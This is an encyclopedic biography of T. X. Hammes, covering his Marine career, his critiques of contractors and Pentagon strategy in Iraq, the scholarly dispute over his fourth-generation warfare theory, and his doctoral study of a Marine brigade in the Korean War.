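# T. X. Hammes: Marine officer, military historian and researcher on future war

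## Marine officer and critic of the Iraq war, 1975 to 2006

Thomas X. Hammes is a retired US Marine Corps colonel, a military historian with an Oxford doctorate and a researcher on future war. He is read mainly for his account of how weaker opponents can defeat rich, heavily equipped armed forces. His earlier work focuses on insurgency and his later work on cheap weapons. Staff and defence colleges in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore have used his publications in their courses, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, where he works.

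An insurgency is an organised, usually long armed and political struggle by a weaker side against a government or an occupying power. Counterinsurgency is the military, political and economic effort to defeat one, largely by winning the population's support. The Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) is the research institute of National Defense University (NDU), the US Defense Department's university in Washington for senior officers and officials. Hammes's last military posting was there, and he returned as a civilian researcher in 2009.

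### Thirty years in the Marines

Hammes comes from American Falls, Idaho. He graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1975 and became a Marine officer. The Senate Democratic Policy Committee's *Witness Biographies* (2006) gives the fullest record of his service, but no dates for his postings. He commanded a rifle company, a weapons company and an infantry battalion. He also commanded an intelligence unit, but sources disagree on its size: *Witness Biographies* and Small Wars Journal's *TX Hammes* list a company, while INSS and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory list a battalion. Between commands he held staff jobs in intelligence, logistics, planning, operations and training, from the regiment up to the Marine expeditionary force, the Corps' largest fighting formation. He finished his military schooling at the Canadian National Defence College, where he was a distinguished graduate, and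 spent a year as a research fellow at the Mershon Center, a strategic studies institute.

In late 2001 Hammes led the Chemical Biological Incident Response Force, a Marine unit of about 500 people that the Corps set up in 1996 because it feared a terrorist attack with chemical or biological weapons. Its members identify the agent, pull casualties out of the contaminated area, decontaminate them and give them initial medical care. The unit's base is in Maryland, less than 30 miles from the Capitol, so the work fell to it when letters carrying anthrax reached Congress. In October 2001 its Marines sampled more than 200 offices in one House building, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *CBIRF takes the Capitol Hill*, and moved mail out of a contaminated postal facility. A hundred of them then went into the Dirksen Senate Office Building, a mission that EBSCO dates to December. Their training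 had never focused on sampling offices, and Hammes credited the junior Marines who worked out how to do it.

Hammes also served five months in Somalia, where American forces intervened in the early 1990s. He mostly recalls how little the Marines had. Their only showers were the solar ones they carried, and they almost never had a hot meal. He also drew a political lesson, telling Manea (2013), in *The Fallacies of Big Expeditionary Counterinsurgency*, that the Americans arrived as heroes, then became an irritant, and before long everyone wanted them gone.

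Official biographies add that he trained insurgents "in various places", but the public record does not show where. The biographies give no country, date or sponsor, and Hammes named none in that 2013 interview, although it was entirely about insurgency.

His final tour was as Senior Military Fellow at INSS, and he retired in mid-2005, though the sources differ slightly on the date. *Interviews*, published by the American public television series Frontline, labels him retired in an interview recorded on 21 March 2005, but on 15 April NPR's *Shifting Tactics of the Iraq Insurgency* (2005) gave his rank without "retired". Only The Org's *Thomas Hammes*, a business directory profile, gives a month, listing him in the Corps until July 2005. This is weak evidence, but it fits thirty years of service from 1975. Frontline probably added the "retired" label when it posted the interview on 21 June.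 If so, Hammes was still a serving officer when he criticised how his own government was using contractors in Iraq.

### Contractors in Iraq

Hammes went to Iraq in early 2004 to run the bases and facilities where the American-led coalition trained the new Iraqi armed forces. The effort was thinly staffed. Major General Paul Eaton, who by his own account led the rebuilding of the Iraqi Army from June 2003 to June 2004 (Eaton 2006, *Oversight Hearing on the Planning and Conduct of the War in Iraq*), never had half of the 250 people his staffing plan called for. Private firms filled many of the gaps, and Hammes formed his view of them while trying to run bases that they serviced.

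Hammes arrived to find that he did not have the contracts he was supposed to enforce. He had a copy of the agreement officials believed they had made, but contracting officers had added and dropped terms in separate negotiations with each company for each base, and had then rotated home. He eventually got the real contracts by asking the contractors for them. One firm, the Saudi Arabia Trading and Contracting Company, refused, so he never learned what he could require of it.

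Even with the text, Hammes had no authority over the firms, because under American law only the contracting officer could correct a contractor's performance. That officer was overworked and might take a week or ten days to reach a problem, so a lot depended on the firms' goodwill. Hammes praised a French company whose American manager would do whatever the base needed. Other firms disputed every clause, since each day without the service saved them money and any lawsuit was years away.

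Hammes's best-known argument is that bodyguards in Iraq could fulfil their contract completely and damage the war effort in doing so. Blackwater, an American security company, had the contract to protect Paul Bremer, the head of the Coalition Provisional Authority, which then governed Iraq. Hammes thought its men professional and patriotic, and said they did "a superb job" of what the contract required, which was to keep Bremer alive. To do that they pushed local drivers to the side of the road, and sometimes off it, so every trip made enemies among people whose goodwill a counterinsurgency needs.

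The firm had no reason to behave differently, because a bodyguard company that loses its client loses its business. A government at war can survive such a loss. Hammes pointed out that the British defeated the insurgency in Malaya even though insurgents killed their senior official there, the high commissioner Sir Henry Gurney, in 1951. He wanted American troops to guard Bremer, since they could weigh the danger to one man against the whole campaign. He also thought it was a mistake to isolate officials from risk. Counterinsurgency depends on persuading people that everyone is on the same side, and the Iraqis he worked with resented being left to take the risks.

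Other security firms also worried him because he saw their guards handle weapons unsafely. The guards wore no name tags or unit badges and travelled in vehicles without number plates, so he could not have reported them. Iraqis saw them all as America's hired guns. He said Iraqis also knew that a contractor who shot one of them could leave the country.

The evidence here is one officer's observation, and Hammes acknowledged that he did not know why officials had picked Blackwater over the military or what a fair price in a war zone would be. He did not estimate how many Iraqis the convoys had alienated. His remedy also assumes that soldiers would have been gentler, which is doubtful. Major General John Batiste, who commanded the 1st Infantry Division in Iraq, said in the Federal News Service's *Hearing of the Democratic Policy Committee* (2006) that overstretched American troops had killed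 and hurt large numbers of Iraqis and made lasting enemies of their families and tribes. Still, a commander can order soldiers to accept more danger for the sake of the campaign, which nobody could order Blackwater to do under its contract.

Hammes had better support for his views on training Iraqi recruits. Contractors trained the first battalions. He accepted that they could teach a man to strip a weapon or repair a vehicle, but he wanted serving soldiers as role models. He had seen contract instructors in their late forties who were 50 pounds overweight. Eaton, who was responsible for the training, told the same hearing that it was obvious within two weeks that the job needed soldiers.

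Hammes thought contractors were useful for some work. He told Frontline that they were best at routine, clearly defined tasks under a settled legal system, and gave the example of a training centre in Kuwait that retired sergeants ran for a private company. He also saw no need for soldiers to clean trailers or fill water tanks inside the Green Zone, the fortified government district of Baghdad. A firm might put a force together in a month, he said, whereas enlarging the Army would take most of a year and require politicians to explain why they needed more troops for a war they had described as over. He was more critical of the comforts that contractors made possible, such as big-screen televisions and several flavours of ice cream, because drivers risked their lives to deliver them and every extra convoy annoyed more Iraqis.

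Another person interviewed for the same Frontline film defended the industry against Pentagon audits suggesting that KBR, a Halliburton subsidiary and major support contractor, had overcharged. He asked for "a little bit of realism", arguing that the government had written the contract under peacetime purchasing rules and then applied it in a war. Hammes also blamed peacetime habits for much of what he saw, so the two men partly agreed. The defence is a fair reply to complaints about bills and paperwork, but it does not address the bodyguard problem, which would have remained even if every invoice had been correct.

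By 2009 Hammes expected the use of contractors to continue, whether or not people approved of it. In Rosenthal's *Joel Rosenthal Interviews Colonel Thomas X. Hammes* (2009), recorded at a conference on military ethics that April, he described contractors as a patch for shortages that nobody had addressed as a strategic question. Replacing them would require a larger army or more reservists on active duty, and few politicians would spend political capital on that. He also described a problem he had not raised in his earlier interview, which was that most contractors were not Americans. A driver from Texas might push through an ambush to help American soldiers in trouble, but a driver from Bangladesh had no such reason, and a local man's loyalty could change when the work moved into his own clan's valley. Hammes (2011) counted 207,000 contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan in March 2010, compared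 with 175,000 troops.

### The call for Rumsfeld to resign

On 25 September 2006 Hammes, Batiste and Eaton, by then retired, told the Senate Democratic Policy Committee that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld should leave office. The hearing was in the Dirksen building, which Hammes's Marines had searched for anthrax five years earlier. The committee is a party body, and all the senators present were Democrats, but one Republican congressman, Walter Jones, also took part.

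Hammes was joining a campaign against Rumsfeld that was already six months old, although the Carnegie Council's *Thomas X. Hammes* counts the three among the first prominent military figures to criticise Rumsfeld in public. Eaton had published an article against Rumsfeld in March. On 13 April The Washington Times (2006) reported that five retired generals, including Batiste, had called for his resignation in recent weeks. The leadership of the party hosting the hearing had also demanded that he go at once, in Senate Democrats' *Democrats Call on President Bush to Replace Secretary Rumsfeld* (2006), dated 6 September.

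Republicans called the hearing, held six weeks before congressional elections, a stunt and circulated a list of retired officers who backed Rumsfeld. Rumsfeld said he had no intention of resigning, according to The Washington Times (2006). He announced his resignation on 8 November, the day after his party lost the elections.

Hammes was milder than the two generals. Fox News' *Retired Military Officers Slam Rumsfeld on Iraq War* quoted Eaton calling the defence secretary "incompetent strategically, operationally and tactically". In *Oversight Hearing on the Planning and Conduct of the War in Iraq* (Hammes, 2006), Hammes began by approving of the official strategy of "clear, hold, build", which meant driving insurgents out of an area, keeping enough forces there to protect the people, and then giving them a government worth supporting. He complained that the administration had not paid for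 any part of it.

Hammes asked for the ambassador to be put in sole charge in Iraq, with real authority over every American agency and contractor. He also wanted the American government to act as if it were at war. The Pentagon had bought only about 1,000 M1117 armoured vehicles in three years, and production stood at 48 a month, although they protected crews much better than the armoured Humvee. In the Second World War, American factories had gone from making a few hundred aircraft a year to more than 50,000 within three years. Finally, he wanted support for the Iraqi government and its forces to become the main effort, with teams of 50 to 60 advisers for each Iraqi battalion instead of ten. Hammes reasoned that Rumsfeld could not correct mistakes he had not acknowledged, and so should step down.

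All three witnesses warned against an early withdrawal, which several Democratic leaders favoured. Hammes said that the United States should plan on at least ten more years in Iraq and needed 60,000 more soldiers. Without them, he said, it had to choose which areas to hold and leave the rest to the insurgents for the time being, because troops who cleared a town and moved on left everyone who had helped them to be killed. He also told his Democratic hosts that Senate Democrats had given up their power in October 2002 by putting off the debate on the war until after that year's election. He misremembered, as the Senate voted to authorise the war that same month.

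Senator Richard Durbin asked Hammes why Iraqis would ever take over the fighting if they believed the Americans would stay indefinitely. Hammes answered that Iraqis had already concluded the Americans would not stay, because Washington had cut the reconstruction money, sent too few troops to hold ground, and let Iraqi soldiers ride in open pickup trucks while forbidding its own to leave base without armour. He rejected the idea that Iraqis lacked courage. Those who had worked for him concealed where they lived and came to work each day along a road that insurgents repeatedly bombed.

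Durbin's worry had support inside the military. The Los Angeles Times' *General*, a report on the hearing, noted that General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, argued that more troops would anger local communities and weaken the Iraqis' incentive to take charge. Hammes later moved a long way towards that position. In 2013 he told Manea that a foreign power should only advise and assist, and should keep its presence small. He argued that a large force gives the host government no reason to reform, while a small one can threaten to leave. This advice is hard to reconcile with the large, open-ended American commitment he recommended to the senators in 2006. He did, however, think the Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual had been necessary in Iraq and had worked there.

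## The Sling and the Stone and the dispute over fourth-generation warfare, 1994 to 2007

Hammes had been writing about insurgency for twelve years when he advised senators on Iraq in 2006. He set out his full argument in his first book, *The Sling and the Stone: On War in the 21st Century* (2004). The title refers to David and Goliath, with the United States as the only Goliath left. The book is about fourth-generation warfare (4GW), which Hammes defined as an evolved form of insurgency that attacks the political will of enemy decision-makers rather than their armed forces. Others had coined the term and devised the scheme of generations, and much of the dispute over the book concerned how he had changed them.

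### From a question to a theory

William Lind, a conservative writer on military affairs, and four officers set out the scheme in *The Changing Face of War*, an article in the Marine Corps Gazette (Lind, Nightengale and colleagues, 1989). They divided modern warfare into three generations. First-generation armies massed men in lines and columns, and second-generation armies massed artillery fire. The third generation relied on manoeuvre. In 1918, German troops slipped past strongpoints to collapse the enemy from behind, and they later used tanks to do this on a much larger scale.

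Lind and his co-authors then offered two guesses about what the fourth generation would be. It might come from technology, with small groups of highly skilled soldiers using robots and directed-energy weapons. Or it might come from ideas. They saw hints of this in terrorism, which bypasses an enemy's army and attacks his society. They stressed that they were posing a question and that their partial answers could be wrong.

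Hammes answered in the same magazine in September 1994. He argued that the fourth generation had already existed for decades as insurgency, beginning with Mao Zedong in China. In *Fourth Generation Warfare* that December, Lind, Schmitt and Wilson called his article "particularly thoughtful", but still held that the coming form of war was cultural conflict outside the nation-state. Few others in the West took much interest. Hammes (2007) recalled that about the only careful discussion was on an al-Qaeda website, where a strategist quoted at length from two Gazette articles in January 2002. Hammes's footnote lists the 1989 article and his own.

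Hammes kept the first three generations but explained them differently. He argued that each shift required political, economic and social change as well as new weapons. Hammes (2005), in *War evolves into the fourth generation*, compared Agincourt in 1415, where at most about 55,000 men fought, with Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, which involved almost 450,000. Muskets and light artillery could not explain the difference. Napoleon also needed a state that could raise and supply such an army, farms productive enough to spare the men, roads and barges to move food, and patriotism to make poorly trained conscripts attack. The second generation, which peaked in the First World War, needed railways, telegraphs, heavy industry and far more taxable wealth.

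Hammes's best example is the German Blitzkrieg of 1939 and 1940. Britain and France had access to the same tanks, aircraft and radios. But their people had lost faith in governments and generals after the slaughter in the trenches, while Germans still respected their army and came to believe that civilians had betrayed it. German officers also studied their defeat honestly, whereas French officers needed the high command's approval to publish anything.

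Hammes was less than fair to his predecessors when he said they explained each generation of warfare by technical solutions to tactical problems. But Lind and his colleagues had attributed the third generation mainly to ideas, and traced the French columns partly to the Revolution. Hammes's account is broader than theirs, but the difference is smaller than he suggested.

Hammes reasoned that because war changes with society, the upheavals since 1945 must have produced a new kind of war. The United Nations had 51 member states in 1945 and 191 when he wrote, and by then states also had to reckon with transnational movements, satellite television and financial markets that none of them controlled. This evidence shows that the world had changed but not that insurgency was the result, so Hammes turned to history to support that claim.

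Mao treated revolution as a political struggle in three phases: organising the peasants, wearing the government down with guerrillas, and finally destroying it with a conventional army. In Vietnam, Ho Chi Minh and his general Vo Nguyen Giap took the political struggle to the enemy's home public. Ho told the writer Bernard Fall in 1962 that beating the Americans might take ten years and that he would marshal public opinion against the war. In Nicaragua, after a series of guerrilla strategies failed, the Sandinistas built a broad coalition that included moderates for show, and undermined foreign support for the regime until it collapsed. Hammes credited them with making Mao's final offensive unnecessary.

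### How the weaker side is meant to win

Hammes described a 4GW campaign from the planner's side. The planner first decides on a message for each audience. The enemy's leaders and voters should come to see the war as endless and costly, the planner's own people should keep up their will to fight, and neutrals should stay out or quietly help. The planner then chooses networks that can carry each message, such as news media, churches, emigrant communities, charities, lobbyists or financial markets. The Sandinistas sponsored visits by American congressional aides and church groups, hoping the visitors would return home and press Congress to cut off aid to the government.

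The planner then needs acts that will make a network pass the message on. The bombing of the UN's offices in Baghdad in August 2003 convinced the organisation that staying in Iraq was not worth the losses. A year later, a fire at oil buildings in southern Iraq immediately affected oil prices. Finally, the planner watches how people react. Iraqi insurgents released a series of beheading videos, learned that the images were hurting their cause and stopped posting them, although the beheadings went on.

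The attackers can do this without winning battles. They need no arms industry because they use materials they find in the society they are attacking, and they have to move only money and ideas over long distances. They mainly need time. Hammes counted 27 years for the Chinese Communists and 30 for the Vietnamese. Eventually the stronger side's leaders decide that their goals are unreachable or not worth the sacrifice, and give up. Hammes thought American spokesmen in Iraq missed this when they called attacks "militarily insignificant", since each attack was front-page news for Congress and the public.

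His clearest example contrasts two Palestinian uprisings in which the same people fought the same enemy over the same land, with opposite results. When the first intifada began in 1987, Yasser Arafat and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) were in exile in Tunisia. Local groups that already provided schooling and medical care took charge, guided by an anonymous council that issued regular "night letters". They limited their violence, so that television showed teenagers with stones facing tanks.

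The leaders reminded Palestinians that they had held out longer than all the Arab states put together. They told Israelis that there would be no peace while the occupation lasted, which made parents doubt whether the territories were worth their children's military service. They presented the Palestinians to the rest of the world as a poor and brave people who wanted a country of their own. Hammes cited a count by the Israeli group B'Tselem of 1,019 Palestinian and 80 Israeli civilian deaths, and argued that Israelis could not reconcile the repression with their image of Israel as a liberal democracy. Israelis voted out the right-wing Likud party, and the Labor government that followed negotiated the Oslo Accords of 1993.

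Arafat then returned, and he and the Israeli security services between them removed the new local leaders from power. In the second intifada, from 2000, Palestinian groups turned to suicide bombing. Israelis and Western governments took this to mean that the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel, and no Israeli government could negotiate on those terms. Israel had meanwhile learned from the first uprising. It gave reporters full access to the bombed sites, presented itself as a democracy under attack, and kept expanding its settlements with little Western protest. In his November 2004 review, *The Sling And The Stone*, Lind singled out this contrast as especially valuable.

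The comparison supports the idea that restraint can be a weapon for the weak, but Hammes left out the PLO's own reasons to settle. By 1993 it had lost its Soviet patron and, after siding with Iraq in the Gulf War, much of its Arab funding. In August 2005, the month his account appeared, Israel began to pull its settlers and soldiers out of Gaza. Hamas, which had sent many of the suicide bombers, called that a victory for armed struggle.

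### The charge against the Pentagon

Hammes was also arguing against a forecast by Pentagon planners. Since the early 1990s they had expected sensors, precision weapons and secure networks to let small, fast forces see everything and win quickly. Under Rumsfeld they called this programme "Transformation". In the book's first chapter, which accompanies an interview with him in NPR's *The Sling and the Stone*, Hammes accuses the planners of ignoring "any action taken by an intelligent, creative opponent". He wrote that they had reduced the enemy to a set of targets and were preparing for opponents who bore no resemblance to the ones Americans were fighting. In January 2005 the Pentagon's own university published a short version of his argument in *Insurgency* (Hammes, 2005).

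He supported the charge with officials' statements from 2003. Bremer spoke in June of isolated attacks by five or six men, and Rumsfeld denied at the end of that month that there was a guerrilla war. General Abizaid did not describe the resistance as a guerrilla campaign until July, more than ten weeks after President Bush had announced the end of major combat. This part of the book has held up best. Even Antulio Echevarria, a historian at the US Army War College and one of Hammes's sharpest critics, agreed that the Pentagon's vision relied too much on technology and left out what an adaptive enemy might do.

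### The 2005 symposium

In August 2005 the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* published Hammes's long restatement of his argument, comments from nine scholars and strategists, and his reply. Terriff, Karp and Karp later edited a book on the debate, *Global Insurgency and the Future of Armed Conflict* (2008). Many of the commentators accepted much of what Hammes wrote about Iraq but objected to the theory he had attached to it.

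Some critics complained that the generations were poor history. David Sorenson put the word "mythology" in the title of his comment, and Echevarria expanded his own comment into a monograph, *Fourth-Generation War and Other Myths*, in November 2005. He argued that, if the model were right, each new generation of warfare should replace the last, but firepower mattered at least as much as manoeuvre in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Hammes had a partial answer, since he had called the model imperfect and had written in 1994 that fourth-generation tactics would mix with older ones.

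Echevarria's point about categories is harder to answer. Massed men, firepower and manoeuvre are ways of using armed force, while insurgency is a kind of war, so it cannot be the next generation after them. The logical successor to manoeuvre would be faster manoeuvre by small, networked, high-technology forces, which is close to the Transformation that Hammes was attacking.

Several critics also said that insurgency is old. Echevarria noted that Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, lectured on guerrilla fighting in Berlin in 1810 and 1811, and that T. E. Lawrence, who fought alongside the Arab revolt against the Turks, considered such wars two-thirds political. A writer in Small Wars Journal added that George Washington's strategy already depended on superior political will. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, argued that the weak have long used these methods against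 the strong, and that what Hammes called the fourth generation is therefore a separate tradition that developed alongside regular war rather than out of it.

Hammes conceded in his reply that it was legitimate to ask why he credited Mao, and answered that Mao was the first to write a clear, concise manual that circulated widely and that others followed. This is a much smaller claim than that a new generation of war had begun, but it has some merit. Clausewitz's lectures mostly taught junior officers how to counter guerrillas, whereas Mao wrote for the insurgents, and the Vietnamese used his model. However, the answer does not rebut Freedman, because a separate tradition can also have an influential textbook.

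James Wirtz said he did not fundamentally disagree with Hammes, but thought Hammes exaggerated both the novelty of 4GW and its effectiveness against conventional forces. Wirtz thought the underlying problem was that many officers would not acknowledge that war is a political contest.

Wirtz has the stronger argument on effectiveness. Hammes claimed that only unconventional war works against established powers, and that the conventional wars since 1945 had ended with a return to the strategic status quo. One of his examples is the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, but Israel captured the West Bank and Gaza in that war, the territories at stake in both intifadas. He acknowledged that insurgents had lost in Malaya, Oman and El Salvador, but still counted those wars in his favour because they changed the societies involved. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, two years after Hammes had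 named them as typical of the groups that turn to 4GW to protect a threatened community.

Echevarria wanted to drop the theory, keep the ordinary concept of insurgency, and add an account of how globalisation had made terrorists and guerrillas more mobile. Yet he praised Hammes's willingness to do the hard work of reform and endorsed much of what 4GW writers recommended, including new counterinsurgency doctrine, better language training and closer coordination between military and civilian agencies. In practice, the two men disagreed mainly about whether the label helped or hurt the case for reforms that both supported.

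### The complaint from Lind's side

Lind objected that the book equated 4GW with insurgency, which he called a major error, whereas the academic critics had said that 4GW was only insurgency. He wrote that the fighting usually looks like guerrilla war, but that who fights and what they fight for are new. He also thought that Hammes misunderstood how such groups win. In Lind's view, they convince everyone, including the enemy's own citizens, that their cause is morally superior, and the enemy leaders' calculation of costs and benefits then no longer matters.

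John Sayen, a retired Marine reserve officer and military historian, was harsher in *4GW*, his reply to Echevarria's monograph. He argued that the monograph attacked a straw man because it used Hammes's "flawed and erroneous definition". Hammes, he wrote, had taken no part in formulating the theory and had never accepted its key concepts.

That goes too far, because the 1989 article had posed a question, and Sayen himself wrote that the theory took concrete form only in 1991, with *The Transformation of War* by the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that states were losing their hold on war. Lind's group welcomed Hammes's contribution in 1994. In January 2006, in UPI's *Outside View*, Lind chose Hammes to represent "the good" among commentators on 4GW and Echevarria to represent "the ugly". In *The Ugly*, he called Echevarria's monograph "a rant, a screed". Still, Sayen and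 Echevarria agreed that 4GW hardly needs a new name if it is just a form of insurgency, and this point damages Hammes's case.

*Is 4GW Dead?*, a later commentary, dates the split between the two versions to the late 1990s, though the disagreement was already visible in 1994. It also notes, as an advantage of Hammes's version, that states can use the same techniques against each other. Israel used them against an insurgency in its publicity during the second intifada.

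### A fifth generation and the test of Iraq

In a 2007 article in Military Review, Hammes moved some way towards Lind's position. He kept his own definition but now discussed at length who fights and why. Following a UN manual, he divided armed groups into those that react to a threat, those that seize a chance for money or power, and those that serve an ideology. He added that many groups mix these motives, and judged ideological groups the most dangerous because they are almost impossible to deter.

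He also thought that insurgents, who had once used propaganda to support military campaigns, now used guerrilla and terrorist attacks to support communications campaigns. In its 2006 war with Israel, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah fired as many rockets on the last day as on the first. The rockets did little damage but suggested that Israel had not hurt the movement badly. After the war, Hezbollah's people handed out cash in the streets while Western governments held conferences about aid.

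Hammes's attempt to extend fourth-generation warfare to states rests on weaker evidence. He reported, without citing a source, that a Chinese company had contracted to send 850,000 workers, some of them armed, to Angola, but nothing on that scale happened.

The article mainly proposed a fifth generation of warfare, in which very small groups, loyal to a cause rather than a nation, would use new technology to challenge states. Biotechnology worried him most, because he expected it to let such a group start an epidemic. He suggested that the anthrax letters of 2001, which his own Marines had dealt with on Capitol Hill, might have been the first attack of this kind. As nobody had been arrested, he inferred that one person or a very small group had sent them. The FBI later concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Ivins worked at the US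 Army's biodefence laboratory, so if the FBI was right, the case is poor evidence that individuals can now do without the resources of a state.

Hammes's warning to NPR that America must be prepared to stay in Iraq for decades was more accurate. American troops left in December 2011, after less than nine years, but returned in 2014 when Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in the Iraqi insurgency, captured Mosul. About 2,500 were there in 2024, 21 years after the invasion.

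The war in Iraq only partly supports his theory. Barack Obama won the 2008 election after promising to bring the troops home, which fits the idea that insurgents win by making a war look not worth fighting. Yet the Sunni insurgents who had done so much to create that impression did not take over the country, and governments led by Shia parties kept Baghdad. Islamic State later tried to hold cities as a state would, but by the end of 2017 Iraqi ground forces and American air power had driven it out in battles that depended heavily on firepower.

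Afghanistan fits the theory better, but Hammes misjudged the war while it was being fought. In 2005 he cited Afghanistan as the place where a low-technology American approach was succeeding, although he expected at least another decade of struggle. The Taliban could not defeat American forces in the field, but they kept fighting until the United States decided to leave, and took Kabul in August 2021.

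## The Oxford doctorate and Forgotten Warriors, 2008 to 2010

In *The Sling and the Stone*, Hammes had praised German officers for studying their defeat of 1918 honestly. At Oxford he applied a similar idea to the Marine Corps. He took a master's in historical research and then a doctorate (DPhil) in modern history at Lincoln College. Hew Strachan, a historian of the First World War, supervised the thesis, which Hammes submitted in the summer term of 2008.

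Hammes (2008), in *Fighting Power*, asked why the 1st Provisional Marine Brigade, a hurriedly assembled force, kept beating the North Koreans in the summer of 1950 when other American units were retreating. He borrowed the term "fighting power" from Martin van Creveld, who used it for whatever makes a force effective in combat apart from its numbers and equipment. When Hammes joined the Corps in 1975, a few Korean War veterans were still serving and told the junior Marines about the brigade. He came to think that much of what they had told him was myth.

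### A brigade assembled in a week

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. One of the first American units to meet the invaders, an under-strength Army battalion called Task Force Smith, lost in eight hours on 5 July. Within a month of the invasion the defenders held only an area of about 90 by 60 miles around the port of Pusan, according to the U.S. Marine Corps.

The Corps had little to send. It had shrunk from 485,000 men at Japan's surrender to 74,279, and its peacetime infantry battalions had four rifle platoons instead of nine. It built the brigade in California around the 5th Marine Regiment and Marine Air Group 33. Doing so "gutted" the division and air wing the men came from, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Korean War*. The National Museum of the Marine Corps puts the brigade at 4,725 men. The men expected 30 days of training in Japan, but the ground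 troops sailed straight to Pusan and were fighting within four days of landing.

In its first offensive, towards Sachon, the brigade drove a North Korean division back 26 miles in four days. It then threw back two breakthroughs at the Naktong Bulge, a loop in the river on the western side of the perimeter. The brigade lost 903 men dead, wounded or missing. A Marine Corps board credited it with about 9,900 enemy casualties, but the Corps was still trying to secure its future in Washington and had a motive to give a high estimate.

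The thesis gives inconsistent dates for the brigade, some of them wrong. The abstract dates its existence from 7 July to 6 September, the preface and conclusion from 7 June to 13 September, and one passage puts its activation on 7 August. The June date is impossible because the war had not begun. Marine Corps accounts date the activation to 7 July and the first sailings to 12 July. Chapin's *U.S. Marines in the Pusan Perimeter* puts the ships' arrival at Pusan on 2 August, while the museum gives 3 August, the day Hammes says the troops unloaded. The brigade left the front around midnight on 5 September and ceased to exist on 13 September. The abstract's end date of 6 September is probably the closing date of the brigade's combat report.

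By the fiftieth anniversary in 2000, Marine writers had agreed that the brigade won because its leaders were veterans of the war against Japan, its units had trained together for a year or more, and its men were fit. Chapin's official history repeated this explanation. Hammes checked these claims against personnel and training records and found that more than half of the brigade's Marines had joined in the week between activation and embarkation. Eighty per cent of the ground combat leaders had held their commands for less than two weeks when the war began, and every air commander at squadron level and above took over after it began.

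He also found that most leaders at battalion level and below had no experience of ground combat. An earlier popular history had claimed that 90 per cent of the officers had been in combat. Both statements could be true, since a Marine officer could have seen action in the air or aboard ship without leading infantry. As for fitness, the commander of the 5th Marines complained in Korea that at least a third of his regiment was lying by the roadside with heat exhaustion. The brigade reported that heat caused more casualties in August than any other cause.

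These records show that the brigade was not a settled, seasoned team. Kenneth Estes, a retired Marine lieutenant colonel who published his own history of the brigade in 2012, also found that it lacked wartime experience, according to HistoryNet. The records are weaker evidence against the claim that the brigade was well trained. The Corps rotated most of its people through combat units on one-year tours, so many of the newcomers had probably trained in such a unit before. Hammes accepted that the brigade had a well-trained core and that parts of the division had exercised hard over the previous winter.

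### Remembering and learning

The brigade was formed in haste and had never trained together, so Hammes reasoned that its success must have come from what the Corps taught all Marines. He therefore studied the five years before the war rather than the few weeks the brigade existed, and looked at six parts of fighting power: culture, education, doctrine, organisation, training and leadership.

He concluded that culture shaped the rest. One side of it, a "culture of remembering", taught Marines what does not change in war, above all friction, fog and chance, while the other, a "culture of learning", taught them how the character and tools of war were changing.

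Remembering began in boot camp, where recruits became Marines before they learned any specialism. The Corps taught them its history, told them that every Marine was a rifleman, and promised that Marines never left one another behind. Hammes argued that these shared beliefs let strangers trust each other in their first battle. The beliefs also helped the brigade move men from the rear into the rifle platoons when it ran short of infantry in mid-August and no replacements were available.

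Hammes saw the same attachment to experience in the Corps' organisation and leadership. Despite the cuts, Marine leaders refused to shrink the 13-man squad that had worked in the Pacific. They also expected commanders to stay close to the fighting. One battalion commander kept his command post within 400 yards of the front at night, whereas the Army's 25th Division ran the Sachon offensive from 20 miles back. For two days the division's commander put his regiments in the offensive under the Marine brigadier, Edward Craig, partly because Craig was on the scene.

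The Corps started learning by admitting that its victory over Japan had hidden serious weaknesses. The Commandant, Alexander Vandegrift, named three: cooperation between aircraft and ground troops, coordination of supporting fire, and defence against tanks. Instructors at Quantico, the Corps' school in Virginia, wrote new doctrine for each, and the Marines in California rehearsed the anti-tank methods in large exercises. The Corps also formed a helicopter squadron in December 1947, when the best helicopter could lift only three passengers. Craig used helicopters in Korea to scout the ground and visit his commanders.

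Some of these efforts failed. In 1947 the Corps broke its divisions into separate battalions, hoping dispersed units would survive an atomic attack. After two years it admitted the scheme had not worked and restored the regiments. It also designed centres to coordinate artillery, aircraft and naval guns but had no money to staff them. At the Naktong, the Marines suffered serious casualties because of poor coordination with neighbouring Army units.

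Hammes also counted fear as part of the Marine Corps' culture. After 1945 the Army wanted to reduce the Corps to light infantry without aircraft, and in April 1949 the Army Secretary, Kenneth Royall, told senators he was proposing to abolish it. Louis Johnson, the Defense Secretary, banned official celebrations of the Corps' birthday. Hammes thought this hostility made Marines train harder, because failure in battle could have ended the Corps.

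The distinction between remembering and learning is useful for describing the Corps, but it is too flexible to prove much. Leaders who keep the old squad are remembering, while changing the division counts as learning, and so does undoing the change. Hammes knew that the brigade had won, so he could fit almost any sensible decision under one heading or the other.

### How Marine pilots and infantry learned to work together

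His most detailed case is close air support, meaning air attacks on enemies near friendly troops. Before the Second World War, all Marine officers attended the same basic school, and Marine pilots had supported infantry in Haiti and Nicaragua. During the wartime expansion, the Corps sent aviators directly to flight school, and the geography of the Pacific then kept them away from the infantry. From December 1943 to April 1945, Marine aviators and infantry fought separately, with the small exceptions of Peleliu and Iwo Jima. Some infantrymen completed a tour without seeing a Marine combat aircraft. At one of the Corps' post-war schools, aviators showed their resentment by turning their chairs to face the back of the room.

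The Corps started by putting the two groups in the same classroom. Its Air-Infantry School ran a 16-week course for classes of about 90, slightly more than half of them aviators. Some students directed strikes from the ground while others flew them, and then they swapped. In the course for lieutenant colonels and colonels, aviation teaching rose from 22½ hours in 1946 to 114 in 1949–50. Only eight of those hours dealt solely with close air support, up from three.

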